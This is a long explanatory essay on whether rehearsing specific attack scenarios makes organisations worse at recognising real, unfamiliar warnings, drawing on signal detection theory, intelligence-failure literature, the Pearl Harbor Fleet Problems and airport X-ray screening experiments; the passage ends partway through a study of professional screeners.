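# Do attack-scenario exercises make organisations less able to recognise real warnings?

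## What is the worry about attack exercises, and how could it be tested?

An attack-scenario exercise is a rehearsal, on paper or live, in which people respond to a specified imaginary attack or emergency. Armies, fire services, hospitals and banks hold them, and developers of AI systems do something similar when they check whether a model would help a criminal. Organisations usually hold these exercises because they expect people who have worked through an attack once to handle a real one better. But some researchers and official inquiries have raised the possibility that people who rehearse particular attacks may come to look for those attacks, and so miss or misread a warning of anything else. A warning here means any available information that should make people think it more likely that an attack or emergency is happening or about to happen.

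Both effects could come from the same exercise, which is much of what makes the question hard.

### What the exercises are for

A planner in the United States can start from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its mildest exercise built around an imagined emergency is the tabletop. People sit together and talk through what they would do in an emergency presented by a facilitator, in order to find gaps in their plans and in their understanding of who does what. In the simplest tabletops, the scenario stays the same throughout. In more advanced ones, which FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* also covers, players receive pre-written messages that change the scenario as they go.

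In a live drill, people carry out a response instead of discussing it. A small drill tests one function, such as evacuation, in one organisation. In a full-scale drill, several agencies move crews and equipment in real time, as in a real incident, partly to find out whether they can work together.

A red team is a group that thinks or acts as an adversary to find weaknesses. Computer security uses the term more narrowly. The glossary entry *red team*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group with authority to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation's defences, to demonstrate both what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The University at Albany (2019) counts as red teaming any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour, provided that somebody measures the results and uses them to improve the defence, so even a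 few analysts arguing the enemy's side on paper would qualify if they met that condition.

Finally, an employer can stage a simulated attack on its own staff without telling them when it will come, for instance by sending a mock phishing email to see who clicks the link. The aim is to measure, and ideally improve, their ability to spot real attacks.

These simulated attacks centre on recognition, but most emergency exercises do not. FEMA's *HSEEP* lists their purposes as familiarising people with their roles, getting organisations to communicate with one another, assessing plans and capabilities, and identifying strengths and areas for improvement. The list does not include noticing that an attack has begun, and in a tabletop exercise the facilitator announces the emergency at the start. This weakens the worry somewhat, since people who never practised detection can hardly have practised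 detecting the wrong thing, though they may still come away with an idea of what an attack looks like. It also weakens, about equally, the claim that such exercises improve recognition.

### Four possible harms

The worry covers at least four different things, and a study that finds one of them has not thereby found the others.

- People miss threats unlike the ones they rehearsed. Guards who have practised for a truck bomb watch the trucks.
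- People take a real event for part of a drill. This needs no change in anybody's skill, only an exercise under way or expected. FEMA asks planners for a process to halt, postpone or cancel an exercise when a real incident needs the same people, but somebody has to recognise the incident as real before that process can start.
- People judge the rehearsed threat too likely and its rivals too unlikely. No alarm need be at stake here. The damage comes through budgets, guard posts and the choice of what to monitor.
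- A completed exercise gives false reassurance. Managers who have watched their staff cope with one scenario conclude that the staff would cope with an attack, and stop looking for gaps.

Organisers hope that exercises help people recognise threats like the rehearsed ones sooner. An exercise could deliver that benefit in full and still do any of the four kinds of harm.

The way planners build exercises makes the worry somewhat plausible. FEMA tells them to draw on their existing threat and risk assessments and on lessons from past incidents and exercises. During play, controllers follow a timeline of scripted events and expected responses. They present these events to players through simulated messages, radar tracks or other inputs, and if a key player does not act as expected, they can send another input to create a further opportunity. In one type of exercise, the timeline keeps activity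 "within predefined boundaries". This approach is sensible for testing whether a procedure works, but it also means that players will seldom meet a threat their organisation had not already thought of.

A reasonable reply to this worry is that planners also tie each exercise to general capabilities, and crews who have learned to share information between agencies can use that skill in a flood as well as in a bombing. Psychologists call it transfer when a practised skill carries over to situations people have not practised. Only testing can show whether transfer happens here, because the design of an exercise does not guarantee it.

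The opinions of people in the field are worth having, but they cannot settle the question either. Kilroy and Brooks (2018), in *Strategic Warning and Anticipating Surprise*, argue that some undergraduate courses rely too much on structured analytical techniques, which are set procedures for working through a problem, such as scenarios and red teaming. Students may then lack the critical thinking they would need to anticipate a surprise. The evidence consists of course syllabi and interviews with teachers and working analysts. Kilroy and Brooks did not test whether students from one kind of course anticipate surprises better than students from another, but their argument is a reason to do so.

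### Seeing less well, or raising fewer alarms

If a study found that people caught fewer real threats after an exercise, that would not prove the exercise had made them worse at recognising threats. They might recognise threats as well as before but be slower to speak up.

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar, and the psychologist Gary McClelland, in a chapter of Fischhoff and Chauvin's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), proposes that intelligence agencies use it to measure their performance. Every item an observer examines, such as a bag, a message or a radar track, gives some amount of evidence of a threat. Real threats give more evidence on average than harmless items do, but the ranges overlap, so some harmless items look more threatening than some real threats. The observer raises an alarm when the evidence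 exceeds a chosen level, called the criterion. An alarm at a real threat is a hit, and an alarm at a harmless item is a false alarm.

Two numbers then describe the observer:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average threat and the average harmless item as the observer perceives them. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell threats from harmless items. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages is c. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative c means the observer readily raises one.

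The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two imaginary people taking a memory test. The first scores 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the second 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their memories are equally good (d′ is 2.0 for both), but the second person says yes far more readily (c = −1). Averaging the correct answers over both kinds of item makes the first person's memory look better, at 84% against 74%.

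In an invented organisation, staff catch 84% of real threats before an exercise and raise false alarms on 16% of harmless items. Afterwards they catch 69%. Whether they have become worse at telling threats from harmless items depends on how often they now raise false alarms.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if false alarms also fall | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
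| Afterwards, if false alarms stay put | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If false alarms drop to 7%, the staff tell threats from harmless items as well as they ever did and have only become more reluctant to raise an alarm. If false alarms stay at 16%, they see less well. (The small rise in c in that last row is a by-product: the midpoint has moved, while the amount of evidence that triggers an alarm has not.)

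The right remedy depends on whether the criterion or sensitivity has changed. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that the cause is usually a change in their criterion. Remedies designed for that cause would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining. If an exercise had made staff reluctant to report warnings, the organisation could ask them to report more freely, but this would mostly produce more false alarms if staff could no longer recognise an unfamiliar attack.

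The organisation's own exercise records are therefore nearly useless for this purpose. If every scenario contains an attack, a player who answers "attack" every time gets full marks, and nobody can calculate d′ because there are no harmless items on which to measure false alarms. Small tests are also of limited use, because with 25 harmless items, the difference between a 16% and a 7% false-alarm rate is only about two items.

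The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence from threats and the evidence from harmless items follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal widths doubtful in some tasks. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion, although it is meant to be independent of it. Researchers can check for this by asking people to rate how suspicious each item seems, but not by collecting only yes-or-no answers.

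### Why disasters cannot settle it

Much of the case for the worry comes from inquiries into attacks and accidents. These inquiries start from a missed warning, and their terms of reference mostly exclude the warnings people caught and the false alarms they raised. Without data on both, nobody can work out whether people were bad at recognising real warnings or spoke up too rarely.

Selection is the larger problem, because inquiries examine organisations that suffered a surprise attack, not those that caught one in time. Even if nine out of ten organisations in the first group had been rehearsing for a different attack, that would not show that rehearsing did harm, since the same might be true of nine out of ten in the second. McClelland, in Fischhoff and Chauvin, makes this point about intelligence agencies. Their public reputation in the 2000s rested largely on missing the attacks of 11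 September 2001 and wrongly reporting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They got no credit for their many correct calls, above all the correct decisions to raise no alarm. He adds that a few isolated events cannot show whether a new method improves performance, and one of his examples of such a method is red-cell analysis, which is closely related to red teaming.

Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators know the attack happened and can easily see which messages pointed to it. The people on duty had to pick out those signals from the noise that Roberta Wohlstetter described in her history of Pearl Harbor. Hindsight also affects how investigators judge exercises, since every scenario differs from the real event in some way and an investigator who looks for a mismatch will find one.

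A disaster can also change people's behaviour by itself. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark, in the Persian Gulf, tracked an Iraqi jet without judging it hostile. The jet fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 of the crew. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the Stark's failure to recognise the threat probably made commanders in the Gulf more prone to false alarms, though two incidents can't prove it. If he is right, anyone who compares an organisation before and after a disaster will have trouble attributing changes to the exercises it introduced afterwards, because the disaster alone would have made its staff jumpier.

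Case records still have some value. A recording of an operator asking whether an alert is part of the drill shows that the confusion can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the same exercises prevented more trouble than they caused.

### What a fair comparison needs

A test needs at least two similar groups, ideally assigned at random. One group does the exercise while the other does ordinary work or some other training. Both should have the same plans and the same official list of threats, because otherwise a researcher may blame the exercise for blind spots that came from the list. Both groups then face a mixture of threats like the rehearsed ones, threats unlike them, and harmless items.

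Suppose (these figures are again invented) that the group without the exercise catches 84% of both kinds of threat, while the exercised group catches 93% of the rehearsed kind and 69% of the unrehearsed kind. False alarms are 16% throughout. Then d′ is 2.0 without the exercise, and with it about 2.5 for rehearsed threats and about 1.5 for unrehearsed ones. The exercise has brought the intended benefit, but also the narrowing people worry about. If every miss does equal harm, the exercise is still worth having when more than five in eight future attacks resemble the rehearsal.

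If the exercised group had instead caught 93% of rehearsed threats and 84% of unrehearsed ones, the exercise would have failed to improve recognition of unrehearsed threats but would not have made it worse. A researcher who compared the two kinds of threat only within the exercised group would find a gap in either case and might call both results narrowing. To tell which result shows harm, the researcher needs to compare the exercised group with a group that did not do the exercise.

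How often threats appear in the test matters too. An attack is nearly certain in an exercise and very unlikely on an ordinary working day. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real targets in airport baggage checks well below 1%. When threats are this rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is good. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 20 of 1,000 employees are users, 68 test positive, but only 19 of them are users. In the fake-ID experiment in *You shall not pass*, changing how often fakes appeared shifted participants' criterion but had no detectable effect on d′. A test in which half the items are threats may therefore measure a readiness to raise alarms that staff do not show at work.

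This design tests for missed threats, and the other possible harms need different measurements. To find out whether an exercise makes people overestimate the rehearsed threat, researchers can ask both groups to estimate its probability before and after the exercise. To test for false reassurance, they can compare people's confidence with their scores, or check whether managers cut back on monitoring. Mistaking a real event for a drill is by far the hardest harm to study, because nobody can responsibly arrange a real attack during an exercise, so the evidence has to come mainly from records.

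McClelland recalls that surgeons performed tonsillectomies on enormous numbers of children before clinical trials began in 1962, after which the operation's estimated benefits fell dramatically. He suspects that randomised trials of intelligence methods may be nearly impossible, and suggests simulated tournaments as a substitute. Some attack exercises are easier to randomise than others. A company can randomly choose which employees receive its fake emails, but a defence ministry has only one army and therefore no control group.

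## Why do organisations miss warnings they already hold?

Because controlled trials are not always possible, historians and social scientists have also studied disasters. Several have proposed general theories of why people fail to act on information they already have. None of these theories was originally about exercises, but each implies something about how exercises affect participants, and the implications do not all agree.

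### Signals, noise and expectations

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, published *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* in 1962. She used "signals" for the information that pointed to the Japanese attack and "noise" for everything that competed with it for attention. Her thesis, as RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises it, was that Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, the United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor might be a target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, which lowered people's guard, as repeated false alarms do.

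The other half of Wohlstetter's argument is that most items fit several explanations, and people tend to pick the one they already hold. *The Yom Kippur War*, a student paper by Segal, Ahn and Jalota, applies her ideas to the surprise attack on Israel in 1973 and gives an example from her book. In January 1941 the Peruvian embassy told the Americans it believed Japan would attack Pearl Harbor by air, and the Americans disregarded the report. They expected any attack to fall on the Philippines and interpreted incoming reports with that in mind.

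Analysts can read a message in light of their expectations without making a mistake. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a message is five times as likely to turn up if a raid on Hawaii is coming as it is otherwise. An analyst who had put the chance of a raid at 2% should now put it at about 9%, and a colleague who had started at 10% should go to about 36%. Both have read the message correctly and differ only in their starting estimates. An analyst who expects an attack on the Philippines makes a mistake if they count the message as support for that expectation when it fits a raid on Hawaii just as well. In signal detection theory, a different starting estimate moves the criterion, while misreading the message lowers d′.

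An exercise could affect how likely officers think an attack is before a message arrives, or how they weigh the message. Officers who have rehearsed a raid on Hawaii may start by giving it a 10% chance instead of 2%. This helps if the raid comes, but hurts if they have lowered their estimate for the real target to compensate. They may also learn what the preparations for a raid look like, and then weigh the message better.

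The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book contains probably the best-known statement of the worry about exercises, although exercises are not its subject. In a passage that the bookseller Powell's reproduces, Schelling locates the danger in "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely. Running the same truck-bomb drill every spring could encourage that obsession. But another passage, which the consultancy SKMurphy quotes, supports the opposite conclusion. Schelling argues there that a contingency people have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it. An exercise on such a contingency would make them consider it seriously. Schelling therefore gives a reason to worry about which scenarios an organisation chooses, but no reason to think that rehearsal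 itself does harm.

Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, reprints a chapter by Davis, who spent half a century in intelligence analysis at the CIA. In it he describes the "paradox of expertise": specialists have more to unlearn before they can accept that something exceptional is happening. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why it was unlikely to fall soon when an aide suggested he turn on the television. One senior analyst said afterwards that the deeper his colleagues' expertise, the longer they took to see what was going on in Eastern Europe. Nobody measured whether this was so. Davis also concedes that an expert's picture of the world is mostly right, because events mostly continue as before, and that analysts could not get through the day's reports without some such picture.

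### Remedies that cost something

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that no reorganisation can prevent such failures, whereas Wohlstetter's account leaves open the possibility that a better-organised government would have caught the signals. Betts's reasons are that the evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgements, and reforms don't last. Above all, leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so they are more often at fault than analysts who overlooked something.

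Betts considers the commonly proposed remedies either impractical or mixed blessings, because each solves an old problem but creates a new one. The student essay *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) sets out Betts's objections.

| Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Treat every threat as serious | It is expensive, and when all threats look equal people respond less to the real ones |
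| Merge or streamline agencies | Rivalries come back, and cuts in staff create new weaknesses |
| Put several competing views before leaders | Ambiguity grows, and leaders can choose the view that suits their policy |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Leaders discount an objection that somebody had to make, or a frivolous view gains standing |
| Teach leaders about their own biases | Few have the time or the interest |

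Attack exercises are missing from the table, but some of the drawbacks apply to them too. Everybody knows that a red team, like a devil's advocate, argues the enemy's case because that is its job. Betts also argues that reforms take money and effort, and that officials let them lapse unless they can see a benefit. If he is right, people will most likely stop acting on an exercise's lessons, which would leave the organisation about as alert as it was before.

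Betts also repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers brought him predictions of war, and he denied them. He was right about 96% of the time, but the two years he got wrong were the starts of the world wars. A sound prediction of an attack can also look like a false alarm, if the enemy calls the attack off because surprise is gone.

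Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, reports that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings. He also describes a trade-off in timing, because analysts who wait for hard evidence warn too late to be useful, but those who warn without it are crying wolf. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this trade-off as a formal decision problem and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. The analyst starts with probabilities for several scenarios, revises them as signals arrive, and at each point either alerts the decision maker or waits to learn more. Rehearsing an attack scenario could change the analyst's starting probabilities, but it would not remove the trade-off.

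After its failures in the 1990s, the CIA used red teams and devil's advocates more and sponsored scenario exercises. Without a scorecard, it had no good way to tell whether these methods helped.

### Trouble that builds up slowly

The British sociologist Barry Turner asked why people miss warnings even when, unlike in a surprise attack, no enemy is hiding them. In *Man-made Disasters* (1978) and an earlier article, he drew on official inquiries into British accidents, including the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto the village of Aberfan. Turner found that such disasters had what he called an incubation period. An organisation holds beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions. Events that do not fit those beliefs then accumulate, sometimes for years, and people overlook or misunderstand them until something happens that nobody can explain away.

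Turner gave several reasons why organisations miss these warnings. For instance, different people hold different parts of the information, and insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders. The reason most relevant to exercises is that dealing with one well-defined danger, which he called a decoy, distracts people from a vaguer and worse one. A rehearsed scenario is a very well-defined danger, so it could easily be a decoy. Turner's evidence shows that decoys occur in disasters, but not that exercises produce them.

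In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which engineers did notice the warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed to hold back hot gas. The rubber seals in those joints had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and carried on, and each safe landing made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People follow the rules and discuss the problem openly, but come to see it as normal.

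*Review-Managing the Unexpected* (McGee's Musings, 2018) describes the same habit at NASA. In its reviews after each flight, NASA took minor failures as evidence that the system was working as designed. A more careful organisation would have treated them as near misses and looked for ways to prevent even those.

Most exercises would do little to prevent this kind of blindness, because they open with a sudden emergency, while the engineers Vaughan studied faced a problem that developed gradually. Her account also suggests that exercises could do harm. If reviewers explain away the failures that occur during an exercise, the organisation ends up more confident than it would have been without it.

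### Plans as expectations

Karl Weick, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe come closest to saying that preparation itself can make people less alert. They study "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which work in dangerous conditions but have fewer accidents than expected. Weick attributes this to how their staff respond to very weak signs of trouble.

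In *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu, Weick argues that most plans are too specific. The detail creates an illusion that the plan covers everything, so once you have a plan, "you tend not to look for things that disconfirm it". On this view, a plan is a set of expectations, and people notice what fits their expectations sooner than what does not, so small discrepancies pass without comment until they become large.

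According to Harvard Business Review's summary of *Sense and Reliability* (2003), a nuclear plant trained its staff in a mock-up that closely matched the real control room. In a real emergency, they froze as the reactor got hotter because they were searching their memories for the training session in which they had seen the same situation.

If this happened as told, the realism that exercise planners try to achieve caused the harm that people worry about. But it is one anecdote, with no comparison to staff who had trained on a cruder mock-up or on none, and who might also have frozen or done something worse. The longer cases have a similar weakness. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) opens with the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico, a planned 300-acre burn that escaped. A close study of the fire can show how expectations misled people on the day, but Weick and Sutcliffe picked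 it because it went wrong, so it has the same selection problem as official inquiries.

Weick's other examples in the interview support rehearsal. Until the 1960s, he says, American paediatricians and radiologists would not consider that parents might be injuring their children, because they would not have known what to do next. Once social workers who knew how to respond joined their teams, they could see the abuse. Weick concludes that people with a larger repertoire of responses can notice more. Most exercises are meant to give people responses, as FEMA's list of purposes showed. He also describes how even a wrong plan got Hungarian soldiers moving when they were lost in the Alps. They found their way out with a map that turned out to show the Pyrenees.

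These examples are also anecdotes, so they cannot outweigh the one about the control room. Still, Weick and Sutcliffe hold up nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, which drill constantly, as models of alertness, so frequent rehearsal must at least be compatible with noticing weak signals. They object to plans so detailed that people trust them more than what they see.

### The raids before Pearl Harbor

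On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet and airfields in Hawaii. Northridge writes in *Pearl Harbor*, an article the CIA has declassified, that the American defence establishment did not suspect that the Japanese fleet was there. American carriers had already made the same sort of attack several times in exercises.

Much of this practice came in the Fleet Problems, large exercises that the US Navy held between the world wars. In January 1929, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the carrier *Saratoga* launched 70 planes at the Panama Canal shortly before 6 a.m. The attack was a complete surprise, and the exercise's umpires ruled that the planes had destroyed two locks and put the canal out of use.

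Hawaii's turn came on Sunday 7 February 1932. American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026), a popular history, tells the story in detail. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded the attackers' two carriers, and everybody assumed that the defenders would find them and "sink" them long before they came within range. Yarnell hid in the rain and wind northeast of Oahu, with lights out and radios silent, and launched 152 planes before dawn. They came out of the clouds over Pearl Harbor and attacked parked aircraft, ships and the Army's headquarters. No fighter rose to meet them, and a day later the defenders had still not found the carriers. (The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum assigns the raid to Fleet Problem XIII. American Heritage places it in the Grand Joint Army and Navy Exercises, which fits the Army's part in the defence.)

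The defending commanders then argued about what the raid meant. They persuaded the umpires to rule that anti-aircraft fire had hit 45 of the planes, about 30%, and insisted that in a real war their battleships would soon have caught the carriers. The umpires' final report did not mention the raid. It concluded that an air attack on Oahu "in the face of strong defensive aviation" would probably expose the carriers to damage and cost the attacker many aircraft. That may have been literally true, but the umpires, reasoning much like Vaughan's engineers, assumed that the defending aircraft would take off, when the exercise had just shown that they might never leave the ground.

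The exercises of 1938 led to a different conclusion. According to the Navy's history of the *Saratoga*, the carrier made another surprise raid on Pearl Harbor that spring, during Fleet Problem XIX, from about 100 miles off Oahu. The World War II Multimedia Database records that planes from the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington* attacked Mare Island and Alameda in California without opposition in late April. An assessment of that operation called defending a coast against fast carrier raids a problem "difficult of solution".

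The Navy kept practising carrier raids after 1929 and, in 1938, still drew the right conclusion from them. This makes it hard to accept the simplest explanation of what went wrong, given in a post published by the U.S. Naval Institute, that officers devoted to battleships forgot the lesson of 1929 and so contributed greatly to the disaster. Some of those officers surely did undervalue carriers.

The Fleet Problems taught carrier crews how to carry out a raid, but they did not teach intelligence officers to infer from scattered reports that one was coming. The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020) describes the exercises as tactical and operational, with grand strategy left to the war planners. The Japanese may have learned as much from them as the Americans did. American Heritage says that Japanese observers reported Yarnell's raid to Tokyo, and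 that a 1936 Japanese Navy War College study recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor.

### Reading the warnings of 1941

On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department in Washington sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, a message that it told him to consider "a war warning". The message said that Japan would probably make an aggressive move within days. It named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and perhaps Borneo as possible targets, and ordered an appropriate defensive deployment. It did not mention Hawaii, because the people who wrote it thought an attack there unlikely. Officers in Hawaii could reasonably take the omission to mean that Washington agreed with them.

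The warning was right about the places it named. Japan attacked the Philippines and landed in Thailand and Malaya within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. Those who expected an attack elsewhere had failed only to imagine that Japan would also strike Pearl Harbor. That mistake is harder to notice than a plain error because so much of the evidence supported what they expected.

The Army's commander in Hawaii, Lieutenant General Walter Short, received a separate message the same day warning that hostile action was possible at any moment. It ordered him to carry out reconnaissance, but to avoid alarming the civilian population. Short replied that he had put his command on alert against sabotage, and Washington did not correct him. His men parked their aircraft close together so they could guard them more easily, which left the aircraft more vulnerable to bombing.

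On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, a radar station on Oahu picked up a large formation of aircraft to the north. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. He interpreted the signal according to what he expected, as Wohlstetter describes, but his expectation came from the day's flight schedule.

Other explanations add to these. Segal and colleagues, following Wohlstetter, say the Army and Navy did not receive the same information, partly because Washington was protecting the secret that it had broken Japan's diplomatic code. Northridge blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. History News Network adds that American planners could hardly believe Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning. Any of these causes might have been enough on its own, so they are difficult to rank, but none of them depends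 on the exercises.

The Americans in Hawaii had rehearsed carrier raids, yet they were more worried about sabotage than about carriers. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if rehearsing an attack made people watch for it at the expense of others. It is weak evidence against such narrowing, because almost four years had passed since the last of these exercises, and both Kimmel and Short had taken command only in February 1941. It is better evidence that staging an attack does not by itself prepare an organisation to recognise a real one.

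The umpires' report of 1932 is still the most likely way an exercise could have done harm, by giving false reassurance. To show that it did, a historian would need to find someone who discounted a carrier raid in 1941 because of it. The best-known document from Hawaii is evidence against this. In March 1941 Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's air forces there, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Navy's patrol planes, wrote in a joint estimate that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu was an air attack, probably from carriers, and that one launched at dawn had a good chance of complete surprise. They wanted daily patrols in every direction, but wrote that they had the aircraft and crews to keep these up only for a very short time. The patrols would therefore have to wait for intelligence that a raid was probable within narrow time limits,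 and no such intelligence reached them.

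## Does practice in spotting known threats make people miss unfamiliar ones?

We can't know how officers who had never taken part in a carrier exercise would have acted in 1941. But psychologists can test the effect of practice on a small scale, by letting people practise on one kind of threat and then showing them another. Many of these experiments use X-ray images of luggage, because airports need the results and because each bag either contains a weapon or doesn't, so answers can be scored as right or wrong.

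Finding the weapon in an X-ray image is still difficult. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that objects in these images lack their usual colours and that overlapping objects show through one another. Airport screeners also have only a few seconds to inspect each bag's image.

### Practising on knives

In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues asked 16 young adults to look for knives in images of bags cluttered with clothes, hair dryers, pill bottles and other everyday things. In each of five sessions, a participant judged 300 images, 60 of which contained a knife, and learned after every answer whether it was right. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

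The experiment used eight knives in two sets of four, and knives in the same set looked more alike than knives in different sets. Half of the participants practised on the first set for four sessions and switched to the second set for the fifth. The other half used the sets in the opposite order.

| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 71% | 80% | 76% |
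| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Looked at or near the knife | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Hits when they had looked at it | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Average time to report a knife | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

By the fourth session, participants caught more knives, and caught them faster, without raising more false alarms. They looked at or near the knife about two-thirds of the time throughout, but they got there sooner and became better at recognising it once they looked. Knives they had looked at but failed to recognise made up 54% of their misses in the first session and 38% in the fourth.

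Hits fell and answers slowed with the new knives, so some of the skill was specific to the knives people had practised on. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates, was roughly 2.2 in the first session, 2.6 in the fourth and 2.5 in the fifth. On the paper's own figures, more than half of the gain in hits carried over to the new knives, so the University of Illinois overstated the loss when it reported in a press release that the improvements "did not carry through" to knives of a different size.

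### Worse than whom?

The fall from 80% to 76% counts as harm only if people who had not practised at all would have done better than 76%.

McCarley and colleagues had no separate untrained group, but their first session comes close to one. Half of the participants started on each set of four knives and all switched sets for the fifth session, so the figures for both sessions cover the same eight knives. In the fifth session, participants who had practised on the other set found more knives than unpractised participants had in the first, and found them half a second sooner. Practice on one set therefore helped with the other, though less than it helped with the practised set.

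By the fifth session, however, the participants had looked through 1,200 images, all made from the same 89 bags. Familiarity with the bags and the task could have raised their scores by more than any narrowing lowered them. To find out, researchers would need another group that looked through just as many bags with a wider mixture of knives, or with none. This matters to an organisation choosing between two kinds of practice, but not to one deciding whether to hold any practice at all, since the net effect was good.

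The test was also undemanding, as McCarley and colleagues point out. Every target was a knife, and the researchers warned participants that the knives in the last session would look different. The study didn't test whether people would notice a gun or a bomb after four sessions of looking for knives.

Other experiments have found larger drops. The University at Buffalo's press release *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes work by the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues, who repeatedly showed people the same targets before replacing them with new ones from the same categories. Detection rose while the targets repeated and dropped sharply at each replacement, a pattern Smith called a "heartbeat". It appeared with abstract shapes and with guns, knives and scissors.

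Smith was following up a pattern that British aviation security had already seen among working screeners, whose scores on test images climbed steadily while the images stayed the same, then dropped when new ones came in. Brunstein and Gonzalez (2010) report in *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training* that people in Smith's experiments still did 6 to 14% better on new targets than they had at the start. They also report that the British screeners, who had trained for months on a library of about 250 images, fell back to their baseline.

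Even in the worst of these results, people returned to their starting level but did not fall below it. The screeners had spent months learning 250 pictures, which was a waste. It was also dangerous, because anyone who read their rising scores on the test images would have wrongly thought that the checkpoint was getting better at finding weapons. The University at Buffalo notes that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the American agency responsible for checkpoints, responded by enlarging its image library and planning to add new images from time to time.

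### Does varied practice help?

McCarley and colleagues recommended training on targets as different from one another as possible. Brunstein and Gonzalez tested a version of this advice on 72 students in six groups of 12. Each student practised for about an hour on 400 bags, half of which contained a target. Two groups looked only for knives, two only for tools, and two for a mixture of knives, guns, scissors and sharp pieces of glass. In each pair, one group searched for the same five objects throughout, and the other for twenty, in batches of five.

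The next day, everybody searched another 100 bags for "any possible dangerous items". The dangerous items were five tools that none of them had seen before. The table gives each group's d′ on that day.

| Practised on | Five objects | Twenty objects |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Tools | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Mixture without tools | 1.98 | 0.83 |

Students who had practised on the mixture were best at finding unfamiliar tools. They did better than students who had practised on other tools, even though the second group's practice was more similar to the test. Students who had spent the hour on the same five tools had learned them very well (d′ of about 3 in practice) but could barely recognise five others. Brunstein and Gonzalez conclude that variety stops people from learning only the individual objects.

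They may be right, but tools are an awkward choice for the test. Students in a pilot study struggled to name the objects in the tool category, and some of those who had practised on knives may have seen a tool in the final test without thinking it dangerous. The figures are also rough, because each group had 12 people.

Five objects prepared people better than twenty, which may be because practice time was the same for everybody, so each of the twenty got a quarter of the attention. Brunstein and Gonzalez accept that the right number depends on how long people train. Five was enough for an hour of training, but 250 was too few for months of it. The practical advice is to vary the kind of threat and to continue with each one until people have learned it.

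Brunstein and Gonzalez, like McCarley, had no untrained group, and nothing else in their design can serve as a baseline. A d′ of 0.3 is little better than guessing. Students who had not practised might have scored the same, which would mean the practice made no difference, or higher, which would mean it did harm.

### Screeners who train every week

Professional screeners train for far longer than students in a laboratory. Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* (2007), followed 97 of them at a European airport for about eight months. The screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week on a computer program that showed threats at harder angles and in fuller bags as each person improved. They took the same test three times. It had 256 images, half with a threat and half without, so it could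 measure sensitivity properly.

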